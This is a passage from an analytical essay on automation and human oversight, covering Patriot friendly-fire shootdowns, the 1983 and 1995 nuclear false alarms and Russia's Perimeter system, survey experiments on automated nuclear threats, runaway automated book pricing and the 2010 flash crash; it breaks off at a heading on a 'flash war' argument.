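McCarthy worked from public summaries, so some of the beliefs he attributes to headquarters are guesses. The Board had already named most of the factors he identifies, but he adds an explanation of how decisions that made sense locally left the battery dependent on a single source of identification. He also acknowledges that tighter criteria may cause a battery to miss a real missile.

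### An F-16 and an F/A-18

On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, Fox News reported from a Central Command briefing. The Defense Science Board says the pilot took the battery for an enemy one. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16* quotes the military analyst Benjamin Lambeth on other aircrews who manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar) and called the air force's radar planes to get a Patriot to break its lock. As with the two border batteries, each side near Najaf reacted to what looked like a threat, though here both belonged to the same country.

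The third incident followed an attempt to make Patriot safer. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted what Hawley calls a "second look" before any launch, so batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the computers in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters told the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready. The interceptor's seeker found no ballistic missile and picked up a Navy F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

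The standby setting was supposed to give people another chance to decide, but one command both prepared the launcher and released the shot. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The procedure also did not require any new evidence about the track before the crew readied the launchers. As with the Tornado, the launch logic worked as its designers had specified. The track was false, but interference can create a false track even when no part is broken.

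Accounts of the incident conflict. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the official summary found that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but gave no further detail. Hawley says there was never a missile track on the jet itself, and that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor, a judgment Hawley attributes to hindsight bias. More than 20 months after White's death, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that Central Command had decided against disciplinary action. Hawley's account is far more detailed and explains why an order to prepare led to a launch, but it is hard to check against such a brief official summary.

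### Two engagements out of eleven

The Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's rate of friendly fire in the war at 18 percent of engagements. According to Hawley's 2007 review, that was two of the eleven engagements by US units. With so few cases, the rate is very uncertain, and a standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. Because it is a share of engagements, it also does not measure the danger to a pilot on any one flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, and Patriot shot down two aircraft.

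The other nine engagements were against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of them successful and the ninth probably successful, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. US batteries fired only two other times, once at the Tornado, misidentified as an anti-radiation missile, and once at the false track, misidentified as a ballistic missile. The rule for anti-radiation missiles therefore led to one launch in the whole campaign, which killed two allies.

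A fairly accurate classifier can do this badly when friendly aircraft far outnumber enemy missiles, and the Defense Science Board puts the ratio at 4,000 to 1. If Patriot had misclassified one flight in 4,500, it would have reported about as many false missiles as real ones. The board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace full of friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to Mode 4. It also found that air-defence systems shared much less information than commanders assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

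### Hawley on monitoring and training

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked the laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The shootdowns did not surprise Hawley, who had warned in an unpublished 1992 paper that Patriot would run into trouble. One of the Army's investigators later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

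Hawley argues that automation turns operators into monitors, and that people are bad at monitoring. They cannot stay alert for long when nothing happens, and a long run of correct results encourages them to skip checks. When something does happen, they need time to work out what the machine is doing before they can judge whether to stop it, but a Patriot crew may have only seconds.

In Hawley's view, the Army made this worse by assuming that a more automatic system required less skill from its crews. After 1991 it used less experienced crews and trained them less. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the training courses did not include this finding. The Army's board criticised the courses for "rote drills" and judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited preparation. Hawley says an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is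 "a de facto fully automated system", even if the rules require a person at the console.

Hawley wants longer training built around difficult and unfamiliar cases. But he also says that expecting people to reliably supervise a complex automated system is unreasonable in many respects, and that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" would mean. If he is right, training can only be part of the solution. The Tornado shootdown supports this view, because the crew that fired was fully trained by the standards of the day. Practice with false alarms might have persuaded them to wait, but they would still have had no other source to consult.

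Hawley would keep automatic mode, because a crew that insists on approving every shot will fall behind if many ballistic missiles arrive at once, and some will get through. The Air Force's response in 2003 shows that restricting Patriot too tightly is also dangerous. After the F/A-18 shootdown, it barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

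### Changes since 2003

The head of RAF Strike Command asked for an IFF check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army rewrote Patriot's software and tested a new coordination centre at battalion level, because it believed two people in a van could no longer run engagements alone. But Hawley reported in 2007 that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" in the software trial, partly because the unit had not been trained well enough.

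By 2017 the Army had accepted that the system could be wrong, which Hawley considers perhaps the most important change. It had added oversight to firing decisions, and instructors taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

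The Navy has since published detailed findings on a comparable case. On 22 December 2024, during fighting with Yemen's Houthi movement, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* draws on the 152-page investigation to report that the ship's data link and IFF had been failing for weeks. Sailors wrongly believed that both systems were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown", and one was mistaken for an anti-ship missile. After the first report of a mistake, almost five minutes passed without an order to cease fire.

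The *Gettysburg* case is also mixed because equipment had degraded, but the official findings concentrate on people. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training, poor cohesion in the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, where sailors did not challenge the mistake firmly enough. Captain Carlson of the *Sides* also regretted not challenging a mistake more firmly in 1988.

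Less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, but Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited unnamed sources who suspected a Kuwaiti fighter. If the sources are right, the incident offers little evidence about automated ground batteries.

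## Nuclear warning systems in 1983 and 1995, and automatic retaliation

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge a single track. Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have a little longer, but a mistake could kill millions of people. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported missile launches after detecting sunlight. In 1995 Russian radar tracked a research rocket that looked like an American missile. Both times people decided to wait, and no attack came. The Soviet Union also built a system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, so that it could retaliate even if its leaders were dead.

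### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet Union's first missile-warning satellites, a system called Oko ("eye"), entered full service in 1982. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, explains their unusual orbits. Each satellite climbed to nearly 40,000 kilometres above northern Europe. From there it viewed the American missile fields across the edge of the Earth, so a rising missile appeared against black space instead of bright clouds. Each satellite could watch the fields for only about six hours a day, so continuous coverage required at least four satellites. The full design had nine, mainly so that several could watch at once, making it unlikely that sunlight would blind them all.

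The detectors probably had a second protection against reflected sunlight. In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) believe that a filter admitted only the narrow bands of infrared light that hot water vapour and carbon dioxide emit in a missile's exhaust. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb this light, so at those wavelengths most sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds never reaches the satellite. The filter also prevented the system from detecting a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, so the system missed the first minute or so of the missile's flight.

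On 26 September 1983 these protections were not enough. According to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, the satellite, the missile field and the sun were in line when the alarm sounded. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but in this alignment, which could occur near the autumn equinox, cloud tops could reflect it towards the satellite like mirrors. The best guess is that there were high clouds over Malmstrom, an air base in Montana, with little air above them to absorb the light. The satellite, Cosmos 1382, would then have detected real infrared light of the kind expected from a missile launch, coming from a missile field.

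The satellites sent their raw images to a ground station south-west of Moscow, where computers searched them for missile plumes. Podvig reports that investigators later blamed software that could not properly handle reflected sunlight. More checks on the same images might not have helped much, because the reflection looked like a plume. A second satellite at a different angle would have been a better check, because the reflection depends on the observer's position. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a blog on nuclear weapons, suggests that eliminating such false alarms may be the most important reason to have two satellites watching every point on Earth. In 1984 the Soviet Union began adding satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator and so view the missile fields from another position.

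Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer that night. The system reported one launch and then four more. Petrov had been told many times in briefings that an American attack would be massive, according to an article in the AI Incident Database, and five missiles did not fit that description. He also did not fully trust the satellites, which were new. When he called the radar stations, they had detected nothing. Scharre, the analyst of autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50. Petrov told his superiors that the system was malfunctioning.

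The small number of missiles was probably his best reason for doubting the warning. The lack of radar confirmation was weak evidence in the first minutes, because satellites can detect a launch tens of minutes before the missile rises above a radar's horizon. He had good reason to distrust the satellites. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, had worked for more than 100 days. The satellites also carried self-destruct charges that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and these destroyed 11 of 31 satellites before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

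Petrov called the false alarm a "malfunction", and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (2022) uses the same word, but there is no sign that a part broke. The alarm looks more like what the car industry's standard calls a functional insufficiency, which had no effect until the sun, clouds and satellite lined up. Still, the designers knew that sunlight was a problem and had chosen the orbits largely to avoid it, so software that mistook sunlight for missiles was not doing what they wanted. The case is borderline, but it resembles the Mars lander more than a failed chip.

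### A research rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, NASA and Norwegian scientists launched a four-stage Black Brant XII rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Scientists had fired many rockets from Andøya before, but this one had a different configuration. Russian radars could measure its speed and altitude but lacked the resolution to identify it.

Forden and colleagues compared the rocket's flight with that of a Trident, the nuclear missile that American submarines carry, and found a series of coincidences. The first two stages dropped away too low for the radar to detect. The third stage burned out below the radar's horizon but coasted up into view, where it trailed the rocket just as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. The fourth stage then resembled a Trident's second stage in speed and altitude, and the nosecone came off at about the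 time a Trident's would.

Although the rocket was flying away from Russia, its path crossed the route that missiles would take from the main American Minuteman fields to Moscow. A Trident missile on that path could have set off several nuclear explosions at high altitude to blind the Russian radars just before a larger attack. Forden and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when data matched this pattern.

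The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, who helped assess it. The Russians reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near the top of its flight, and then ended the alert. The Oko satellites probably reassured them. A shot to blind the radars made little sense without an attack to follow it, and Oko, which was at full strength that month, would have detected a mass launch from the American missile fields within minutes.

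However, the satellites could not rule out an attack by submarines. Trident missiles launched from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars first detected them, and those launched from the Pacific could have arrived without warning. Based on the data they had, the Russians therefore took a real risk by waiting.

This alarm fits "working as intended" much better than the one in 1983. The radars accurately tracked a real object that met the criteria for a threat. Those criteria were too broad to distinguish a Trident from an unusual research rocket, just as Patriot's were too broad to distinguish an anti-radiation missile from a Tornado. But this time the people in charge had another source of information and enough time to use it. Russian experts make a good case that the episode proved their system works.

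The outcome in 1995 also depended on how well Russia's warning satellites were working. *Reducing a Common Danger*, a 2001 Cato Institute paper by Geoffrey Forden, counts four false nuclear alerts in about twenty years, including American ones. Satellites caused the one in 1983 and showed in the other three that there was no attack. By the spring of 1999, so many Russian satellites had failed that Russia could not watch the American missile fields for almost five hours a day. If the Norwegian rocket had been launched during such a gap, Yeltsin would have had much less reason to feel reassured.

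### How close was nuclear war?

Podvig's history gives reasons to doubt that the world was as close to war as popular accounts suggest when they call Petrov the man who saved it. The Soviet Union never had a warning system that covered every possible launch area, and it did not try very hard to build one. In practice, it required the system to detect only attacks large enough to threaten its ability to retaliate, not isolated launches. Podvig concludes that early warning had a rather limited role in Soviet nuclear operations. If so, a report of five missiles would probably not have led to a launch, even if Petrov had passed it on as genuine.

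Much depends on what Soviet doctrine required. Russian experts have said that their forces would launch under attack only after detecting a massive American strike, but some Western analysts believe a smaller one would have been enough, and outsiders cannot easily settle the question. It also matters how closely people higher in the chain of command would have examined the report. Podvig himself writes that a country planning to launch before enemy missiles land has so little time that its procedures "have to be almost automatic".

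Soviet leaders were also unusually worried about an American attack in 1983. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an early version of a study by the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, describes a Soviet computer program called VRYAN, which estimated the risk of an American first strike. The Soviets gave it selective data that tended to confirm their fears, so even correct calculations could make those fears look like independent findings. Its estimates contributed to a scare that autumn, in which the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

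Podvig's view of the later danger seems to have changed. In 2000 he, Forden and Postol warned that the risk of accidental nuclear war might be greater than ever because Russia's satellites and radars were failing. In 2002 he wrote that the risk of an irreversible decision based on a warning error was "virtually nil", because Russian officers knew how poor the system was and would not rely on it. This is a good argument about 2002, and it oddly implies that a bad warning system may be safer than a fairly good one. It applies less to 1983, when the satellites had only just entered service and the Soviet military was trying to make them work. Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, still finds concern about such an error understandable, since it would be catastrophic.

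The sceptics are probably right that war did not depend on Petrov alone, because several people would have had to accept a strange report before anyone launched. But this argument relies on people being able to reject the machine's warning, so it would not apply to a system that had to respond.

### What a system bound to respond would have done

Scharre writes that an automated system in 1983 would have done "whatever it was programmed to do", so the result would have depended on the rule it followed. If the rule had been to retaliate when the satellites reported a launch, the Soviet Union would have started a nuclear war in response to a false alarm caused by clouds. In 1995, a rule to retaliate when the radars reported a Trident missile would have started a nuclear war in response to a research rocket.

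A better rule would have required both satellites and radar to detect the attack. A system following it would have held fire both times, because the radars detected nothing in 1983 and the satellites detected no launches in 1995. Sunlight that sets off a false alarm in an infrared detector does not produce a radar echo, so radar is a fairly independent check. But the satellites of 1995 could not reliably detect a Trident launch, so the system would also have held fire during a real submarine attack. Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite report also uses up most of the missile's flight time, and strategists who want automatic retaliation usually want it because they are afraid of losing that time.

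An engineer could have written part of Petrov's reasoning into a rule, such as "ignore attacks of fewer than fifty missiles", but his suspicion that the new satellites did not work properly would have been harder to turn into one. Scharre adds that a machine would not have understood the stakes as Petrov did.

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre, suggested that this may be less true of newer AI. A language model can have some idea of what a nuclear war would mean, and developers can train it to be cautious. It could also reason about why anyone would attack with only five missiles. This is a fair reply to the claim that no machine could do what Petrov did. But Petrov's reasoning is now famous, so a model trained on published text could repeat it and still be bad at judging a new kind of alarm. Nobody can test that judgment properly, because there are very few real alarms to learn from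 and two nuclear-armed states have never fought a nuclear war.

### Perimeter

Perimeter addressed a different fear, that an American strike might kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) describe it in *Delegating Destruction*, someone first had to activate the system, which then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If the sensors indicated one, the system checked whether it still had a communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-ranking official in a protected bunker.

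On this account Perimeter was only semi-automatic, because it transferred launch authority automatically but a person still had to launch. That person would have been much less able to check a warning than Petrov, who could telephone the radar stations and his superiors. An official in a sealed bunker, with no contact with Moscow and a machine reporting nuclear explosions, would have had little reason to doubt the report and few ways to check it. It is uncertain how free the official would have been to refuse. The system's present condition is also uncertain, and Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

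Perimeter would almost certainly not have been triggered in either 1983 or 1995. The sunlight that caused the first alarm and the research rocket that caused the second produced no ground shocks or radiation, and the leaders were alive and in contact. Requiring evidence of explosions is a much stricter test than requiring a warning. Perimeter may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch by mistake, because leaders who are sure that someone will retaliate if they are killed have less reason to act on a doubtful alarm.

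But a single nuclear explosion near Moscow, perhaps from an accident with a Soviet weapon, could satisfy both conditions by setting off the sensors and cutting the link to the leadership. It is hard to know from outside whether the real system had some protection against this.

### Are automated threats more credible?

In a 2019 article, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needs its own automatic retaliation system because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles leave leaders too little time to respond. An enemy may be tempted to launch a surprise attack if it believes the attack could kill the president and cut communications before anyone can retaliate. Automatic retaliation would remove that temptation. This argument is strongest for a country with few weapons or fragile communications, and weaker for one whose submarines are likely to survive. Deterrence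 also depends on the enemy knowing that the system exists and believing that it is switched on.

Schwartz and Horowitz examine how an aggressor could use automation to make its threats of nuclear war more believable. Carrying out such a threat against a country that can strike back would be close to suicide, so the other side may not believe it. The economist Thomas Schelling compared these crises to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because the computer's decision does not depend on whether the launch is suicidal.

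Three survey experiments in Britain tested this. Participants read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin decides whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked in this way, and said whether Britain should take part.

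Participants in the first study read an explicit statement that a computer would make the final decision. The second study left out that statement because a real system might include an override, which made it a harder test. The third study used the same milder wording with Members of Parliament, who each read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 members of the public, 2023 | Study 2: about 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Study 3: 117 MPs, 2024 |
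|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Estimated chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change (28.2% against 26.3%) |

The results from the public support the theory reasonably well, but the MPs' answers are harder to interpret. In the theory, people back down because automation makes the threat more credible. Automation did make the MPs less willing to cross the line, but it didn't make them think a launch was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about what a machine would do, or thought an automated threat would give them a better excuse with voters. Both explanations are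 plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

The effect among MPs is also small. Nine percentage points of 117 people is about ten or eleven MPs, and the difference on the full seven-point scale was 0.18 points. Making the nuclear threat explicit made a larger difference. *Out of the Loop Again* reports that in the first study, after a vague warning, 35 percent of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat of either kind. A leader could therefore get much of the added credibility from an explicit threat without handing the decision to retaliate to a computer.

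The scenario also leaves out a difficult step, because British and American intelligence agencies have already confirmed that the system is on. A real government would have to consider whether Putin was bluffing or had kept a way to turn it off. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat, but think that even a small chance that the system is real might have some effect.

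### The cost of a more credible threat

A more credible threat can still make nuclear war more likely. In the first study, between 42 and 47 percent of participants supported crossing Putin's line, depending on the version. Suppose, for illustration, that these figures were the chances that NATO would cross it, and that automation lowered the chance from 47 to 42 percent. If Putin would carry out the threat one time in ten, the risk of a nuclear launch without automation is 47 percent of 10 percent, or 4.7 percent. With a machine that always launches when NATO crosses the line, the risk is 42 percent. Automation would reduce the risk only if the chance of a launch after a crossing stayed below about 11.2 percent, and a machine built to make a launch more certain would almost surely exceed that.

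Automation would look worse if the calculation included false alarms. The AI system in the survey acts on reports from warning sensors, which were wrong in 1983 and misleading in 1995. Perimeter is a poor precedent for that system because it waited for nuclear explosions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, call Perimeter "fundamentally defensive" and distinguish it from automation that a country could use to protect a conquest. They do not recommend either kind. They worry that an aggressive leader may accept the danger to gain the bargaining advantage. Such a leader may even welcome the danger, because fear of an accident could also persuade the other side to back down.

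Other objections apply to defensive systems too. An attacker could hack the system, either to start a war between two enemies or to prevent retaliation. Machine-learning systems are hard to inspect, and there are almost no real data on nuclear attacks with which to train them. Even people who see advantages in nuclear AI, such as Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, want a person to decide whether to use the weapons. They argue for better warning, which could give leaders more time and fewer false alarms. Their argument seems much stronger than the case for an automatic launch, because a leader can ignore a warning.

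It still carries risks, though. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Arms Control Today, 2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warns that leaders under stress are prone to automation bias, and that faster warfare will leave them less time to think. Petrov distrusted the satellites partly because they were new and unreliable. He might have been less sceptical of a system with the kind of long, accurate record that worried Hawley.

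For now, the Pentagon does not seem to be in a hurry to use AI in nuclear operations, which Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say are "taking a back seat" to its use of AI for planning, intelligence and office work. The United States, China, Britain and France have made some public commitment to human control of nuclear weapons, but Russia, which inherited Perimeter, has not.

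## The 2010 stock market crash and the idea of a "flash war"

In April 2011 a bookseller on Amazon was asking $23,698,655.93, plus $3.99 shipping, for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies cost as little as $35.54. The $23 million price came from two sellers' pricing programs, which had been reacting to each other for weeks and had no upper limit.

The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he worked out the two rules by watching the prices change. Once a day, a program used by the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later, bordeebook's program raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own a copy and meant to buy profnath's if an order came in, which would explain the margin. Each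 rule makes commercial sense on its own, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 every day, doubling it roughly every three days. At that rate, a $135 book takes 51 days to pass $23 million.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had finally looked at it. Bordeebook's program followed it down to $134.97.

### When an exchange grows and when it dies out

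Each program multiplied the other's last price by a fixed response factor. The exchange grows with every cycle if the product of the two factors exceeds 1, and shrinks until it dies out if the product is below 1.

The same arithmetic applies to two armed forces. Suppose that West answers every attack with one 1.1 times as large, and East answers with one 1.2 times as large. Each round multiplies the size of the attacks by 1.32, so after ten rounds they are about 16 times as large as the original. Neither rule looks reckless, and an officer might well call a 10 percent larger response proportionate. If West answers at 0.8 while East keeps answering at 1.2, each round multiplies the size by 0.96, and after ten rounds the attacks are about two-thirds as large as the original. West can therefore stop the growth alone, even though East always hits back harder, but only if West keeps its own factor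 below about 0.83.

This way of thinking is older than automated weapons. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist, described arms races with a pair of equations in the first half of the twentieth century. If *x* and *y* are the two states' stocks of arms, then

dx/dt = *k*y − *a*x + *g*

dy/dt = *l*x − *b*y + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, *a* and *b* measure how much the burden of its own arms restrains it, and *g* and *h* represent lasting grievances. The race stabilizes if *ab* is greater than *kl* and keeps escalating if *kl* is greater. The booksellers' programs had no equivalent of *a* or *b*, because raising a price costs a seller nothing until a customer goes elsewhere.

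Real conflicts are harder to measure, because an attack has no single size and two governments may disagree about how large the last one was. If both sides want to match each attack exactly but each overestimates the damage it has suffered by 10 percent, the product of the two factors is 1.21, and the attacks grow almost sevenfold in ten rounds. The factors can also change during a conflict, as people become frightened or reconsider.

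The rule also gives the growth per round but not how long a round takes. Ten rounds between two governments might take months, with many chances to reconsider, while two automated systems could get through ten rounds before anyone had read the first alert.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

People who worry about such exchanges usually point to the stock market. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent in under five minutes and recovered most of the loss within about twenty, with no news that could explain either movement. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated and released their joint findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

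Prices had been falling all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further fall in shares it owned. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and it trades electronically on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange. A program handled the sale, aiming to sell at a rate equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume "without regard to price or time".

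High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first. These firms avoid holding large positions, so they quickly resold them, often to one another. The joint report compares this to a game of hot potato. In one 14-second period, the firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

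The selling program's rule used trading volume as a stand-in for demand. As the same contracts changed hands repeatedly, volume rose although few new buyers had appeared, and the rule called for faster selling. For the program's own sales to make it sell ever faster in this way, each contract it sold would have had to lead to more than 11 trades. It is uncertain whether this ever happened. In any case, the program had a fixed total to sell, unlike the booksellers' programs.

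Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The steepest drop began at about 2:41. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had lost nearly 5 percent in three and a half minutes. Buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard pauses trading when waiting orders are about to push the price beyond a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new starting price. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its price before the drop.

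The pause applied only to Chicago, and many individual shares kept falling. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for $39.98 at 2:46, for one cent at 2:49 and for $39.51 at 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level. Many of these trades came from small investors who had standing instructions to sell if a price fell.

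Kirilenko and colleagues find that the high-frequency firms' computers behaved normally that afternoon. Using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, they compared the firms' buying and selling, second by second, with movements in the price. The pattern during the crash was the same as on the three days before. The firms were also too small to absorb the sale. Together with slower traders who played a similar role, they never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, while the mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000.

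### Who or what caused it?

In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a British trader, with manipulating the E-mini market over several years, including on the day of the crash. Sarao had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. Such orders make other traders believe many people want to sell. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. A judge later sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to Bloomberg's *Trader Blamed for 2010 Flash Crash Gets No Jail for Spoofing* (2020). He had already spent four months in a London jail.

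The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes how Sarao's program kept a block of sell orders a few steps above the market price on 6 May and moved them whenever the price moved, so that almost none would result in a trade. The program changed the orders more than 81,000 times that day. They made up 20 to 29 percent of all sell orders in the market, and Sarao admitted that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance between sellers and buyers.

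The orders from Sarao's program left the market at 2:40, just before the steepest fall, so they could only have contributed to the crash by driving buyers away beforehand. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) tested this idea in *The Flash Crash*, using order data accurate to a thousandth of a second. They found little or no relationship between orders as far from the market price as Sarao's and later price movements, and concluded that he was highly unlikely to have caused the crash. They cannot rule out that some firms' programs reacted to those distant orders by withdrawing from the market. But the joint report's explanation, a very large and clumsy sale in a nervous market, fits the data without any contribution from Sarao.

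Aldrich and colleagues also question whether the five-second pause deserves as much credit for the recovery as it usually gets. As the crash began, reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 arrived later and later, so traders were seeing old prices mixed with new ones. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports were labelled as delayed, and the recovery started almost immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could not trust the data and returned once they could trust it again.

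They call this finding preliminary, and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery but not sufficient. No one can settle the question from a single crash, because the two changes came so close together. The possibility still matters to anyone who wants to copy the Chicago pause, since stopping for five seconds may do little good if people are just as confused when trading resumes.

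### Trading halts before and since

The United States already had rules for stopping the whole stock market, introduced after the crash of October 1987, but they were not triggered in 2010. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022) explains that the market fell by 9 percent, short of the lowest trigger of 10 percent. A slightly bigger fall would not have stopped trading either, because the rules did not allow a halt at the 10 percent level after 2:30 in the afternoon.

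In 2012 the SEC lowered the triggers for halting trading to falls of 7, 13 and 20 percent in the S&P 500. A fall of 7 or 13 percent now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next morning. Regulators also introduced a safeguard for individual shares that prevents trades outside a moving band of prices. If a share stays at the edge of its band, trading in it pauses. The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made these bands permanent, noting that over 90 percent of episodes at the edge of a band end within five seconds.

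Setting the width of a price band poses much the same problem as setting the criteria for a Patriot battery. A band that is too wide lets absurd trades through, while one that is too narrow interrupts trading when a price has good reason to move. The pauses have also caused problems. After a turbulent morning in August 2015, the exchanges had to change how they restarted trading, because inaccurate opening prices could set off repeated pauses.

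The evidence that trading halts calm a whole market is weaker than their popularity suggests. The old rules first halted the American market in October 1997. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices quickly fell to the threshold for the next halt. The new rules first triggered halts in March 2020, on four days within a ten-day period. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that these halts had reduced volatility, but the SEC judged the evidence "not conclusive", although it saw no sign of harm.

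South Korea's circuit breaker has triggers at falls of 8, 15 and 20 percent, and it stopped trading on 28 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Prices fell by more than 8 percent again the next day, and trading stopped for the eighth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026). Investors were selling because they doubted that technology companies' spending on AI would pay off, and a 20-minute halt was not going to change their minds. A halt is most useful when falling prices cause more selling and people would stop selling if they had time to assess the situation.

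### Scharre's flash war argument

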